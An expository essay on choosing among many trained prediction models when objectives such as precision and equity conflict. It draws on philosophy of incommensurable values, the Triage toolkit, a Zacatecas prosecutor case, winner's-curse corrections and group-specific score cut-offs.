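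When there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are also enough for a single scale. Each option can be given a score equal to the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If officials rank Model 2 above Model 1, and Model 1 above the caseworkers' present practice, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. A better option always scores higher because, by transitivity, it is at least as good as everything the worse option is at least as good as, and its score also counts itself, which the worse option's score does not. This works however many values lie behind the ranking, and whether or not they share a unit. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a shopper who can rank every bundle of apples and oranges and so has a utility function, although apples and oranges differ in kind.

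An infinite range of options needs a further condition, continuity, which means that tiny changes to two options don't reverse a clear ranking between them. Suppose precision and equity can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the city thinks any gain in precision outweighs any loss in equity. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it. Each level of precision would need its own stretch of numbers to separate the best equity from the worst, and there are more levels of precision than there are non-overlapping stretches on the number line. A city choosing among a few hundred finished models can ignore this problem.

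Without a common unit, scores of 3, 2 and 1 give only the order of the models, so the city cannot average them over possible budgets or use them to value a lottery between two models. To do either, it would need to know how much better one model is than another, or to rank the lotteries themselves. But a pluralist who can rank every model can still choose between them using a single score for each.

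### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that some options cannot be ranked relies on cases like this one from Raz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Someone must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem better either.

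The eviction programme's models can take the place of the careers, since Model 1 reaches more tenants in need and Model 2 serves the two districts more equally. A third model, Model 1+, differs from Model 1 only in giving one place to a southern tenant in need instead of one who is not in need. This raises precision from 60 to 60.5 per cent and the recall ratio from 0.50 to 0.52.

1. Neither Model 1 nor Model 2 is better than the other.
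2. Model 1+ is better than Model 1.
3. Model 1+ is not better than Model 2.
4. If Models 1 and 2 were equally good, anything better than Model 1 would be better than Model 2. Model 1+ would then be better than Model 2, which contradicts step 3.
5. So Models 1 and 2 are not equally good, and neither is better.

No utility function fits these judgements. It would have to give Models 1 and 2 the same number, because neither is better, and Model 1+ a higher number than both.

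Officials could easily make these judgements. For example, they might think that reaching a southern tenant in need counts for between 1.5 and 2 times as much as reaching a northern one, but be unable to narrow the range.

| | Northern tenants in need | Southern tenants in need | Total if a southern tenant counts 1.5 | Total if a southern tenant counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 30 | 135 | 150 |
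| Model 1+ | 90 | 31 | 136.5 | 152 |
| Model 2 | 66 | 44 | 132 | 154 |

Model 1 is ahead of Model 2 at a weight of 1.5 and behind it at 2, and the extra tenant in Model 1+ changes neither result. But if Model 1's list included 33 southern tenants in need instead of 30, it would beat Model 2's at every weight in the range.

### Four readings of the gap

Philosophers disagree about what such a range of weights means. On one view, which Wang describes as a minority position, the range reflects only our ignorance of the correct weight. Suppose the correct weight is 1.8 and nobody knows it. The totals are then 144 for Model 1, 145.2 for Model 2 and 145.8 for Model 1+. Model 2 is better than Model 1 and worse than Model 1+, so steps 1 and 3 of the argument are both false.

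Another reading is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that it is neither true nor false that Model 1 is better than Model 2. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) sets out the philosopher John Broome's argument that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. With Model 2 held fixed, Model 1 is clearly worse if its list includes 20 southern tenants in need and clearly better if it includes 40. If a zone of incomparability lies in between, its upper edge is surely vague, so for some number it is false that Model 2 is better, but neither true nor false that Model 1 is. Broome's "collapsing principle" rules this out, because it implies that Model 1 is better whenever it is false that Model 2 is better and not false that Model 1 is. The zone would then need an implausibly sharp edge, so Broome concludes that all of it is vague.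 Critics have offered many counterexamples to the principle. The vagueness reading is still simpler, since everybody already accepts that words such as "better" have borderline cases.

Raz accepts the judgements that neither model is better and that they are not equally good, and he holds that there is no hidden fact about the correct weight.

Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds, but suggests that the options may be "on a par", a fourth way two things can compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her argument. A version of Model 1 with only 20 southern tenants in need is plainly worse than Model 2, so the two are comparable. Adding one tenant is a small change in a single respect, which shouldn't make two comparable things incomparable. After ten such additions, Model 1 must therefore still be comparable with Model 2, although it is neither better, worse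 nor equally good. This reasoning is uncomfortably like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

If officials merely don't know which model is better, a single scale exists, although nobody can write it down. If "better" is vague, each way of making it precise gives a complete ranking, but nothing selects one of them. If Raz or Chang is right, there is no such scale. The small-improvement argument can't be used to tell which of these is true, since officials would hesitate in the same way in every case. De Unánue and Sobrino's claim that institutional problems are "irreducibly" multi-objective may be true, but officials' difficulty in ranking models is not enough to prove it.

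### Choosing when nothing is best

The city has to adopt something even if its ranking has gaps. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. If Models 1 and 2 are the only candidates and are incomparable, both are maximal but neither is optimal. Sen argues that a reasoned choice requires only a maximal option.

Sen's example is a man called Ashraf, who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but cannot do both. Ashraf may reason as carefully as anyone could and still find that neither choice is at least as good as the other. He can still rule out worse outcomes, such as the destruction of all of Iraq. Sen calls such a gap in the ranking assertive, because it is a conclusion of reasoning. A gap is tentative if more information or thought might close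 it. Someone who must act before then should still take a maximal option. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved because it could not tell which of two haystacks was better, when it should have eaten either. Officials who suspect there is a correct weight but have run out of time to look for it are in a similar position.

Choosing from the undominated models fits this standard, because a dominated model can't be maximal if every model is better than those it dominates. But some undominated models are not maximal. Suppose Model 5 reaches 120 northern tenants in need and five southern ones. Its precision, 62.5 per cent, is the highest of any model, so nothing dominates it. Its weighted totals are 127.5 at a weight of 1.5 and 130 at a weight of 2, and they are lower than those of both Model 1 and Model 2 at every weight in the officials' range. The officials should therefore reject Model 5,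 although it is on the Pareto front.

Satisficing, which De Unánue and Sobrino recommend, is more lenient because it allows officials to choose a good-enough model even when a better one is available. Chang's view is stricter than Sen's in one respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options. Officials may therefore choose either of two models that are on a par, but they have no justified choice between two that are incomparable.

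Maximal choices can also go wrong in sequence. Suppose the city starts with Model 1+, switches to Model 2 at its first review and to Model 1 at its second. Neither switch is to a worse model, yet the city ends up with a worse model than it started with. Broome answers that when the city chooses Model 2 over Model 1+, it also decides against anything worse than Model 1+, so it should keep Model 2 unless it repudiates its earlier decision. An institution that retrains its models every year can follow this advice only if it keeps a record of the models it turned down.

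### Better on every dimension

Discarding dominated models relies on a principle that Hedden and Muñoz defend in *Dimensions of Value* and call Strong Pareto: if A is better than B on one dimension and at least as good on all the others, then A is better overall. This principle also supports step 2 of the small-improvement argument. One more tenant in need is a tiny gain, but Hedden and Muñoz argue that a tiny improvement is still an improvement.

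Chang objects that values can form organic unities, in which the balance of the parts matters as well as the amount of each. A life with more pleasure and no less of anything else might be worse because it is lopsided. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters in itself, it is another dimension. For example, one life might score 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. If balance is minus twice the gap between the two scores, the first life gets 0 for balance and the second gets −100. The second life is then better on pleasure but worse on balance, so Strong Pareto does not rank the two. Balance might instead matter through diminishing returns. If overall value is the sum of the square roots of the scores, a life with 49 and 49 has a value of 14, while a life with 100 and 0 has a value of 10. On this view, more pleasure always makes a life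 better, but by less when the life already has plenty.

They give a similar answer to cases where one can have too much of a good thing. If cowardice and recklessness are both faults, the relevant scale is closeness to the right amount of courage. Similarly, a recall ratio of 1.3 is not better than 1, so a city that wants parity should measure the ratio's distance from 1.

These replies protect the principle, but they make its results depend heavily on which dimensions are listed. If the dimensions are recall in the north and recall in the south, a version of Model 1 that reaches one more northern tenant in need dominates Model 1. If parity is a dimension too, the new version is slightly worse on it, so neither model dominates. Another version reaches only 45 northern tenants in need and the same 30 southern ones. Its recall is 7.5 per cent in both districts, so parity is perfect. Model 1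 does not dominate this version, although it reaches twice as many northern tenants in need and just as many southern ones. Philosophers who doubt that equality is valuable in itself use cases like this to raise the levelling-down objection. If an institution includes parity in its list, models of this kind can stay on its front.

The wording of the principle also matters. Strong Pareto requires A to be "at least as good" on the other dimensions. Hedden and Muñoz show that a version requiring only that A be "not worse" leads to contradictions when options can be incomparable on a single dimension. In their example, three people each lead one of three lives. Life x+ is slightly better than x, and y is incomparable with both.

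| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | y | x+ | x |
| Second person | x | y | x+ |
| Third person | x+ | x | y |

A is better than B for the third person and incomparable for the other two, so the looser principle ranks A above B. It also ranks B above C because of the first person, and C above A because of the second, so the ranking is circular. The same could happen with interpretability if caseworkers find a short checklist and a points system incomparable in how easy they are to understand. Analysts should not discard the checklist merely because the points system is more precise and no worse in other ways.

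### Do Pareto methods only postpone the problem?

Wang objects that Pareto methods cannot distinguish incomparable options from other undominated ones. Two models on the Pareto front may be incomparable or equally good, or one may be clearly better overall. In Wang's extreme example, preventing the Holocaust does not dominate having a piece of cake if cake counts as an objective at all. Weighted sums have the opposite defect because they rank every pair of options, so they never identify a choice as hard.

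Wang's objection is aimed at AI agents that choose on people's behalf, and it is weaker when people make the final choice. Wang discusses research on the distribution of donated livers in the United States, in which a team simulated hundreds of policies, plotted the trade-offs between deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left the decision to policymakers. Policymakers can judge which pairs of policies are hard to choose between, even though the plot doesn't show it. Analysts can also help by applying Wang's own remedy, which is to score the options under several acceptable sets of weights. If one option scores highest under every set, it is better. If the options tie under every set, they are equal, and if their order changes from one set to another, the choice is hard. Wang presents this as a concept and has not tested it, but it is simple to apply to finished models, as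 the example with weights of 1.5 and 2 showed. Officials must still agree on the ends of the range, which may be almost as difficult as agreeing on a single weight.

Wang also notes that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it through deliberation. A record of the choice doesn't show which. The same is true when officials choose Model 2, so analysts who infer weights from past selections could mistake an arbitrary pick for a settled priority and build it into the next model.

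Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that Pareto methods defer the weighing of values without removing it. To act, a system has to pick one policy from the Pareto front. It can do so by an implicit weighting, by an arbitrary tie-break, or by asking a person each time, which is impractical on a large scale. Spizzirri also reads Berlin as showing that no utility function can represent human values completely. Here Spizzirri infers too quickly that options cannot be ranked when the values behind them lack a common measure. Berlin himself ranks some options, since he defends compulsory schooling on the ground that ignorance is worse than the restraint needed to prevent it. But he also denies that clear-cut answers are always possible, even in principle, which gives Spizzirri some support.

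A defender of selection can accept that the weighing still has to happen, since the point of training many candidates was to postpone it until officials could see the candidates. Asking people is also practical, because a city chooses a model perhaps once a year, while an automated system may make thousands of choices a day. Picking one model also doesn't commit officials to a rate of exchange. Choosing Model 2 over Model 1 is consistent with any weight above about 1.7 and, if both models are maximal, with having no settled weight.

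The objection that the choice is arbitrary is harder to answer. If officials pick Model 1 only because Model 2 is no better, a southern tenant who would have had a place under Model 2 can fairly ask why, and the officials can say only that their choice was permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang holds that people can create reasons by committing to one of two options that are on a par. A city could therefore commit to putting the worse-served district first, and then choose Model 2 for that reason. It would still owe an explanation to the northern tenants, who could point out that the city was equally free to commit to reaching as many people as possible.

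## How are many models trained, compared and narrowed down?

Officials can compare models only after someone has trained them and measured them in the same way. Triage, the open-source toolkit introduced earlier, does this for many models. An analyst describes the programme in a configuration file, and the software trains a model for every combination of settings the file allows, tests each on later data and stores the results. The officials' final choice depends heavily on their selection rule, and comparing many models tends to make the winner look better than it is.

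### Starting from an action and a date

The analyst first needs to know what the institution will do with the list. De Unánue and Sobrino say that if no action follows from a prediction, there is no problem worth solving. In the eviction programme, the action is help from a caseworker, k is 200, and the outcome is losing a home within a year.

The next choice is the cohort, meaning everyone or everything the programme could act on at a given date. For housing inspections, the cohort might be the houses already built and occupied on that date, according to *Using triage for a Project*, a guide from Data Science for Social Good. Triage rebuilds the cohort for each date and computes features only from what the agency knew by then. If a tenant missed a payment in March but the landlord reported it in May, the features for April do not include it.

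Suppose the city wants to know how well a model would have done on 1 January 2024. Outcomes take a year to appear, so the newest cohort the model can be trained on is from 1 January 2023. The model scores the tenants in arrears at the start of 2024, and the analyst counts how many of the 200 it scored highest lost their homes during that year. Triage repeats this test at fixed intervals, working backwards from the latest date the data allow, so each combination of settings is tested several times.

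The common alternative is to shuffle all the records and test on a random portion. A model could then be trained on evictions from 2024 and tested on those from 2023, perhaps picking up the effect of a rent rise that had not yet happened in 2023. De Unánue and Sobrino call shuffling an "epistemological contradiction" in institutional work, because it ignores time when testing a system that operates in time. They accept it for fixed benchmarks and scientific data that don't change.

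### What the search can vary

The training grid lists learning algorithms and the settings to try for each. An example grid in DSSG's guide includes logistic regression and decision trees. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and the grid lists six strengths of penalty on large weights. Decision trees sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the grid lists six depths and three values for each of two limits on how finely a tree may divide the data. That makes 6 + 6 × 3 × 3 = 60 combinations. The largest ready-made grid includes random forests, each of which averages the predictions of 10,000 trees.

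Triage can also repeat the grid on different sets of features. If the city has data on payments, households and neighbourhoods, the software can train on all three groups and on each pair, which makes four sets and 240 candidates. Six test dates bring the total to 1,440 trained models. DSSG's *Experiment Algorithm Deep Dive* explains that the software treats the six versions of each candidate as one "model group", so that analysts can follow its results over time. An analyst can also write the caseworkers' rule of thumb as a classifier and add it to the grid, so that the baseline goes through the same tests as the other candidates.

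De Unánue and Sobrino want the search to cover the whole data product. They count the features, the cohort, the treatment of missing data, the span of history and the retraining schedule as hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), alongside the algorithm's own settings. This is sound, since all of these affect who ends up on the list. Dropping the neighbourhood data might change recall in the south more than any change of algorithm would. Retraining every three months instead of once a year might keep precision steadier when rents are changing, but it takes more staff time.

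One run of the Triage software can try many sets of features and several spans of history, but it takes only one cohort and one retraining interval, so comparing cohorts or intervals requires separate runs. Comparing recall between cohorts also requires a common denominator. Suppose the city considers only tenants who are at least two months behind on rent, and 600 of the 1,000 tenants in need meet that condition. A list that reaches 120 of them has a recall of 20 per cent within the cohort but 12 per cent among all tenants in need.

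For every test date, Triage records precision and recall at the list lengths the analyst chooses, and it can also record disparities between groups. Tied scores complicate this, especially for simple models that give many people the same score. Suppose 150 tenants, 90 of them in need, score above 0.6, and another 100, 40 of them in need, score exactly 0.6. Precision at 200 could then be anywhere from 45 to 65 per cent, depending on which 50 of the tied tenants get the remaining places. Triage stores the worst case, the best case and the average over many random orderings, which here would be about 55 per cent.

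### The Zacatecas lists

The Zacatecas prosecutor's office is a real example of most of this procedure. Its early-attention unit takes in complaints and tries to settle the simpler ones quickly. The whole office receives about 1,831 new files a month and formally closes 746. At the end of 2025, it had a backlog of 64,202 files in the earlier stages of investigation, according to GlobalMedia's *Zacatecas enfrenta rezago de 64 mil carpetas de investigación*.

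For the weekly lists of 300, Sobrino and colleagues counted a file as resolved if it left the unit within six months, because the prosecutors could do nothing more with it or because another unit took it over. They trained on cases from the whole office but ranked only the unit's own open files. The records ran from 2014 to 2024, and the researchers tested each model on weeks in 2023 and 2024 using only data from before each test.

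| Method | Mean precision at 300 |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.735 |
| Extra trees (a more randomised kind of forest) | 0.691 |
| Logistic regression | 0.618 |
| Decision tree | 0.573 |
| Random choice | 0.258 |
| Ranking by past closure rate for the type of crime | 0.253 |

The best forest was almost three times as precise as either baseline. But ranking by type of crime, one of the baselines, did no better than the other, drawing files at random, so it was easy to beat. Neither baseline is what the prosecutors were doing before. A harder test would compare the forest with a ranking by recent activity. The forest's strongest predictor was how often a file had been re-initiated in the past year, which happens when it moves between units. Since a transfer out of the unit counts as success, a clerk who picked the files that had moved most recently might do fairly well too.

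Sobrino and colleagues compared the algorithms on mean precision alone and looked at other objectives separately. In preliminary checks, precision and the share of files listed varied more in small municipalities than in the state capital. They also listed the 1,000 files ranked least likely to move, so that lawyers could check whether the legal time limit had passed. About 319 files on the forest's list seemed to be past the limit, though other assumptions about the exact offence gave figures from 110 to 652. They did not make any of this part of a stated rule for choosing the model. De Unánue and Sobrino cite this system as an example of their approach. It shows that a grid and dated tests can produce a precise model, but it offers little evidence about choosing among several values.

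The procedure doesn't guarantee a useful model either. When the team repeated it for the unit that handles cases without a known suspect, precision was much lower and the advantage over the crime-type baseline was modest.

Precision on past data also does not show whether the list helps anyone, because a file that is likely to close may close whether or not it is listed. Sobrino and colleagues therefore designed a randomised trial. Each week for six weeks, the model would pick the 600 most promising files, and the team would mark a random 300 for priority review while the rest followed the usual path. After six months, the team would compare about 1,800 files in each group. This would test whether priority review makes a promising file close sooner, but not whether the model finds better files than prosecutors do, because the model selects the files in both groups.

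The paper, dated January 2026, describes the trial as planned in some passages and ongoing in another, and no results seem to have appeared since. In July, Fuentes (2026), in *De identificar un caso a la "antigua" a detectar hasta a 25*, reported on a separate project in which the same university built another model from the prosecutor's data to identify women at high risk of further violence.

### Five candidates and several rules

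Suppose another city with 200 places has tested its candidate models over four years and narrowed them down to five. The recall ratio compares recall in the city's worst-served district with recall in the rest of the city.

| Model | Mean precision | Precision in the worst year | Recall ratio | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 400 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 400 |
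| C | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 12 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 60 |
| E | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 8 |

C is better than D in every column, so D is dominated and the city can drop it. Each of the others is undominated.

Dropping dominated models removes fewer models as the number of objectives grows. If 1,000 models had unrelated scores on two objectives, only seven or eight would remain on average. With five unrelated objectives, about 157 would remain. Real objectives are usually related, which changes these numbers, but officials may still be left with too many models to review.

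Audition, the part of Triage that handles selection, starts with a different filter. DSSG's *Intro to Audition* explains that the analyst sets a minimum value for a metric, a maximum distance from the best model, or both, and the software removes any model group that fails in any period. This is quick, but it can remove undominated models and keep dominated ones. If the city required precision of at least 0.62 in every year, it would drop A and E and keep D.

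The city then needs a selection rule, and plausible rules disagree.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest mean precision | A |
| Highest precision in the worst year | B |
| Recall ratio of at least 0.75, then highest mean precision | C |
| Equal weights on mean precision and recall ratio | E |
| Mean precision above the present 0.62 and recall ratio of at least 0.9 | E |

Every undominated model is the best choice under some reasonable rule, so a city that has trained and measured its models without error still has most of its decision to make.

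Satisficing, the last rule in the table, leaves one model here only because the standard for equity is strict. With a minimum ratio of 0.8, both C and E would be good enough, and the city would need another way to choose between them. With a minimum of 0.97, no model would pass, and the city would have to relax its standard or train more models. Satisficing also depends on measuring present practice properly. E's worst year, at 0.60, falls below the caseworkers' average of 0.62, but whether that matters depends on how the caseworkers did in that same year.

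Triage offers eight rules for choosing a model. Six rank models on a single metric, using its latest value, its average, an average that favours recent periods, an average with a penalty for instability, its variance, or how often the model comes within a set distance of the best. Another picks at random, for comparison. The only rule that uses two metrics takes their weighted average, so the software closest to De Unánue and Sobrino's argument handles competing objectives with the weighted sum that they find inadequate. One example in the documentation combines precision at 100 with recall at 100, although the two metrics always rank models identically on any one test date.

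Triage can also test the rules used to select models. A rule's regret is how much worse its chosen model performs in the next period than the best model available. The eviction programme's Model 1 had precision of 72, 64, 58 and 46 per cent over four years, and Model 2 had 56, 55, 55 and 54. A rule that picks the model with the highest average so far would choose Model 1 for the third and fourth years, with regrets of 0 and 8 percentage points. A rule that picks the steadiest model so far would choose Model 2 both times, with regrets of 3 and 0. The second rule did better, although two decisions are very little evidence to judge it by.

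### Putting priorities in order

Officials who can't assign weights to their objectives can often say which one comes first. A lexicographic rule compares models on that objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Freitas adds a tolerance, so two models count as tied when their difference is too small to matter. In one of his examples, a classifier with accuracy of 0.69 and fairness of 0.85 beats one with accuracy of 0.70 and fairness of 0.80, because the gap in accuracy is within a tolerance of 0.01 and fairness then decides.

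Freitas argues that a lexicographic rule's tolerance, set at 1 to 5 per cent of an objective's range, is easier to defend than a set of weights, and that the order of priorities affects the result far more than the exact tolerance. The rule also returns one model instead of a long Pareto front, but users never see what a different order would have given them. Freitas therefore suggests hybrids, in which users rank related objectives within a group, such as recall before precision, and then prefer one model to another if it is at least as good in every group and better in at least one.

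Tolerances can make the ranking circular when there are more than two models. Suppose the city puts mean precision first and the recall ratio second, with a tolerance of 0.02 on each. A and B are tied on precision, so B wins on the ratio. B and C are tied on precision, so C wins on the ratio. But A is 0.03 more precise than C, so A beats C on precision. The winner then depends on the order in which the software compares the models.

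The city can avoid this by measuring the tolerance only from the model with the highest precision. With a tolerance of 0.02, A and B remain, and the city picks B for its better ratio. With a tolerance of 0.03, C also remains, and the city picks C because its ratio is the best of the three. The choice of tolerance therefore matters, because it sets the most precision the city will give up for any gain in equity, however small.

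### Searching for the trade-offs

A fixed grid tries the same combinations whether or not they look promising. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) presents a more directed search called ManyFairHPO. Its evolutionary algorithm trains a batch of models, keeps those that are undominated and well spread across the front, and alters and recombines their settings to make the next batch. Stakeholders look at the front and discuss which measures of fairness conflict and what harm that might do before setting weights.

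The experiments used five public datasets, three types of model and five objectives. One objective was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The other four measured unfairness. Three of these measured gaps between groups, in selection rates, in recall and in error rates generally, and the fourth measured different treatment of individuals with the same true outcome. Searching on all five objectives at once produced fronts about as good as those from separate searches that each paired the F1 score with one measure of fairness.

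Robertson and colleagues also compared ManyFairHPO's search with the constrained training method from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. When fairness meant equal selection rates, ManyFairHPO's models dominated in most trials for 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and model type. Its results were less consistent when fairness meant equal error rates. On the law-school data, the constrained method did better in all ten trials for two of the three model types.

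The data strongly affected which measures of fairness conflicted. With random forests on the COMPAS data, searching for equal selection rates found better models for equal recall than searching for equal recall did. A complete search for equal recall would have found those models too, so 1,000 evaluations per run were not always enough to find the true front. The best compromise may therefore be missing from the front that stakeholders see.

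A case study on law-school admissions shows how the method is meant to be used. A university cares about academic standards, and its equality committee cares about diversity. They begin with equal weights on the F1 score and equal admission rates, then compare two models from the search. One cuts the gap in admission rates between Black and white applicants from 23 to 18 percentage points, but partly by admitting more Black applicants who are labelled unqualified in the data. Both sides worry that if those students struggle, later models will learn to predict failure. They add individual fairness as an objective, change the weights to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and choose the model with the highest weighted sum.

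The two sides are imaginary, so the case shows that such a conversation is possible, but not that real committees would have it or agree. The final weighted sum can still miss a model that lies in a dent in the front, though Robertson and colleagues allow for other formulas. They also tested their models on shuffled data, so they don't show how these trade-offs hold up over time. Unlike a grid alone, their method has people revise their weights after seeing what a particular weighting would do, which is when the earlier objections to weights are weakest.

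Even a good front may contain too many models for people to compare one by one. In *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025) group models by the features they rely on, after adjusting the distance measure so that models with similar accuracy and fairness tend to fall together. They demonstrate the method on public data about incomes and bank marketing. Officials could use it to discuss a few types of model instead of dozens of individual ones. De Unánue and Sobrino would be wary of the grouping because they regard feature importance as a product of the algorithm and weak evidence about the system it models.

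### The price of picking the winner

Every test result is partly luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true precision of 0.70, and the city tests each on one list of k = 150. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured precision, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.037.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the luckiest of 100 models will on average score about 2.5 standard errors above its true precision. With a true precision of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.037, that model would appear to have a precision of about 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.037 ≈ 0.79, but next year it would most likely score about 0.70. The top score would be about 0.76 with 10 models and 0.82 with 1,000.

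*Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this effect by its usual name, the optimizer's curse, and cites earlier research in which overfitting during model selection was as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

In practice the models' errors are strongly correlated, because the models are tested on the same people and their lists overlap. Suppose any two lists share 120 of their 150 names. Luck with those 120 people affects both models equally, so it doesn't help either one win. The correlation between their errors is about 0.8, and the winner's expected advantage from luck is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45. The best model's measured score would be about 0.74 instead of 0.79. Averaging over several test years reduces this advantage further.

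In the Zacatecas results, precision of 0.735 on 300 files has a standard error of about 0.025 for a single week, and the published figures average many weeks. The forest's lead of almost 0.12 over logistic regression is therefore too large to result from picking the luckiest of many models. The order of the three best forests, however, may be due to chance, as may A's lead of 0.01 over B in the invented table. If A's and B's lists overlap by four-fifths, the standard error of that difference is about 0.01 even after four years of tests. A tolerance based on such standard errors would be less arbitrary than a conventional 1 or 5 per cent.

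Measures of equity are often much noisier than precision, because they depend on small numbers of people. The eviction programme's Model 1 had a recall ratio of 0.5, but its list included only 30 southern tenants in need. If each tenant's result is independent, a 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from about 0.34 to 0.74. For Model 2, whose ratio was exactly 1.0, the interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.43. A city that searches hundreds of models for one with a ratio close to 1 will partly select for luck, so it should expect the ratio to move away from 1 afterwards.

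The simplest remedy is for the analysts to choose a model using only the earlier test dates and then measure it once on the latest period. Among the 100 equal models, the winner's 0.79 would fall to about 0.70 on the new data, a figure that the selection has not inflated. Sobrino and colleagues did something close to this when they tested their three best forests on additional data up to January 2025, and precision held steady. This works only once, because if the city dislikes the result and tries its second choice on the same period, it is using that period to choose a model.

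Holding data back also has a drawback, since the most recent year is often the most informative one for choosing. And it can't correct every kind of overestimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which analysts use a model both to choose the best treatment and to estimate its benefit. The model is accurate on average and the analysts split their data properly, yet the estimated benefit is entirely illusory because the chosen treatment is one the model happens to be wrong about. A city is exposed to this problem if it uses a model to estimate how many evictions its visits would prevent, but not if it only counts evictions on past lists.

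A second remedy is to report an interval that accounts for the search. The usual 95 per cent interval around the winner's 0.79 runs from about 0.72 to 0.87 and misses the true value of 0.70. One correction widens each of the 100 intervals until all of them are likely to contain their true values at once. The winner's interval then runs from about 0.66 to 0.92, which includes the true value but is too wide to be much use for planning. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a method that adapts to the amount of selection bias and remains valid however the candidates' errors are related. It also covers runners-up, which helps an institution that wants to know whether its second choice is really worse.

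The third remedy is to fix the selection rule in advance. With its default settings, Triage's six single-metric rules come in 11 variants. An analyst who tries them all and keeps the one with the lowest regret is searching again, this time over rules and with only a few periods of evidence. Leaving the rule open also lets people pick one that favours the model they already wanted. Satisficing also reduces the problem. If all 100 models comfortably beat the baseline and the city takes the first one it examines, the measured precision is a fair estimate because the city did not choose the model for a score that might have been lucky.

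Officials can choose the rule after the search, as long as they fix it before the final test. They need to see some candidates before they can state their priorities, which was the main reason for training many models. They can study the front on the earlier periods, argue about whether a recall ratio of 0.75 is worth three points of precision, and change their minds as often as they like. They then write down the rule and the model it selects, and the analysts open the last year of data only after that.

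## How much precision does equity cost?

A city that wants its list to serve two groups equally can choose a more equitable model and accept lower precision. It can also keep its most precise model and set a different score cut-off for each group. In the few public programmes where researchers have tried this, it removed most of the disparity in recall and lowered precision by no more than about two percentage points. But one research group did most of that work, and precision can fall much further when a model predicts much better for one group than for another.

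### A list of 150 in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office handles misdemeanours, and many of the same people return repeatedly. One of its units wanted to offer them social services, such as addiction treatment, instead of ordinary sentencing. Planning services for each person takes a lot of staff time and cases move quickly, so the unit had to prepare the plans before people returned. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe the model they built to choose 150 people to prepare plans for.

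The researchers linked about 2.5 million cases to 1.5 million people and kept everyone with more than one earlier case or jail booking. At the start of 2017 there were 415,614 such people, and 4.4 per cent of them had a new case or booking within six months. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 did (73 per cent). The researchers also made predictions for the second half of 2017 before they had any records from it, and 104 of the 150 highest-scoring people (69 per cent) had a new case or booking. This second figure is a better guide to the model's performance because nobody could have used it to choose the model. But the 4.4 per cent is only what a random draw would achieve. The number of recent offences was among the model's best predictors, so comparing the model with a list of the people who had the most recent offences would have been a harder test.

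The list did less well on equity. Recall was similar for Black and white people but considerably lower for Hispanic people. The researchers measured equity by recall because the programme helps people, and a false positive does little harm when a plan takes effect only if the person returns. Recall was very low for every group, reaching only 0.81 per cent in the best-served one, because the list had 150 places and 18,374 people came back.

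### Moving the cut-offs

The researchers gave each group its own cut-off to even out recall. The four-step procedure needs a past period with known outcomes.

1. Sort the people in each group by score.
2. Go down each group's list and record the share of its people in need reached so far.
3. Go down all the lists together, keeping recall level across the groups, until the total number of people equals k.
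4. Note how many places each group received, and give the same numbers to the highest-scored people in each group next time.

Recall can only rise or stay the same as a list gets longer, so each k has one solution, apart from ties.

In the eviction programme, Model 1's list of 200 had 140 northerners and 60 southerners. Suppose the procedure gives these results.

| | Northerners listed | In need | Recall, north | Southerners listed | In need | Recall, south |
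|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 140 | 90 | 15% | 60 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Group-specific thresholds | 90 | 66 | 11% | 110 | 44 | 11% |

The city takes places from 50 northerners, 24 of whom are in need, and gives them to 50 southerners, 14 of whom are in need. It reaches ten fewer tenants in need overall, and precision falls from 60 to 55 per cent:

change in precision = places moved ÷ k × (share in need among those added − share in need among those removed) = 50/200 × (0.28 − 0.48) = −0.05.

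These are exactly Model 2's results, so the city could have had them without training a second model.

The first few moves barely lower precision. If the scores are equally reliable in both districts, a northerner just above the single cut-off and a southerner just below it have about the same chance of being in need, say 38 per cent. The gap widens as the city moves more places. If it widens steadily, the fiftieth move replaces a northerner who has a 58 per cent chance of being in need with a southerner who has an 18 per cent chance. Stopping after 33 moves would raise the recall ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, enough to pass the 80% rule, and the city would reach about four fewer tenants in need, rather than ten fewer.

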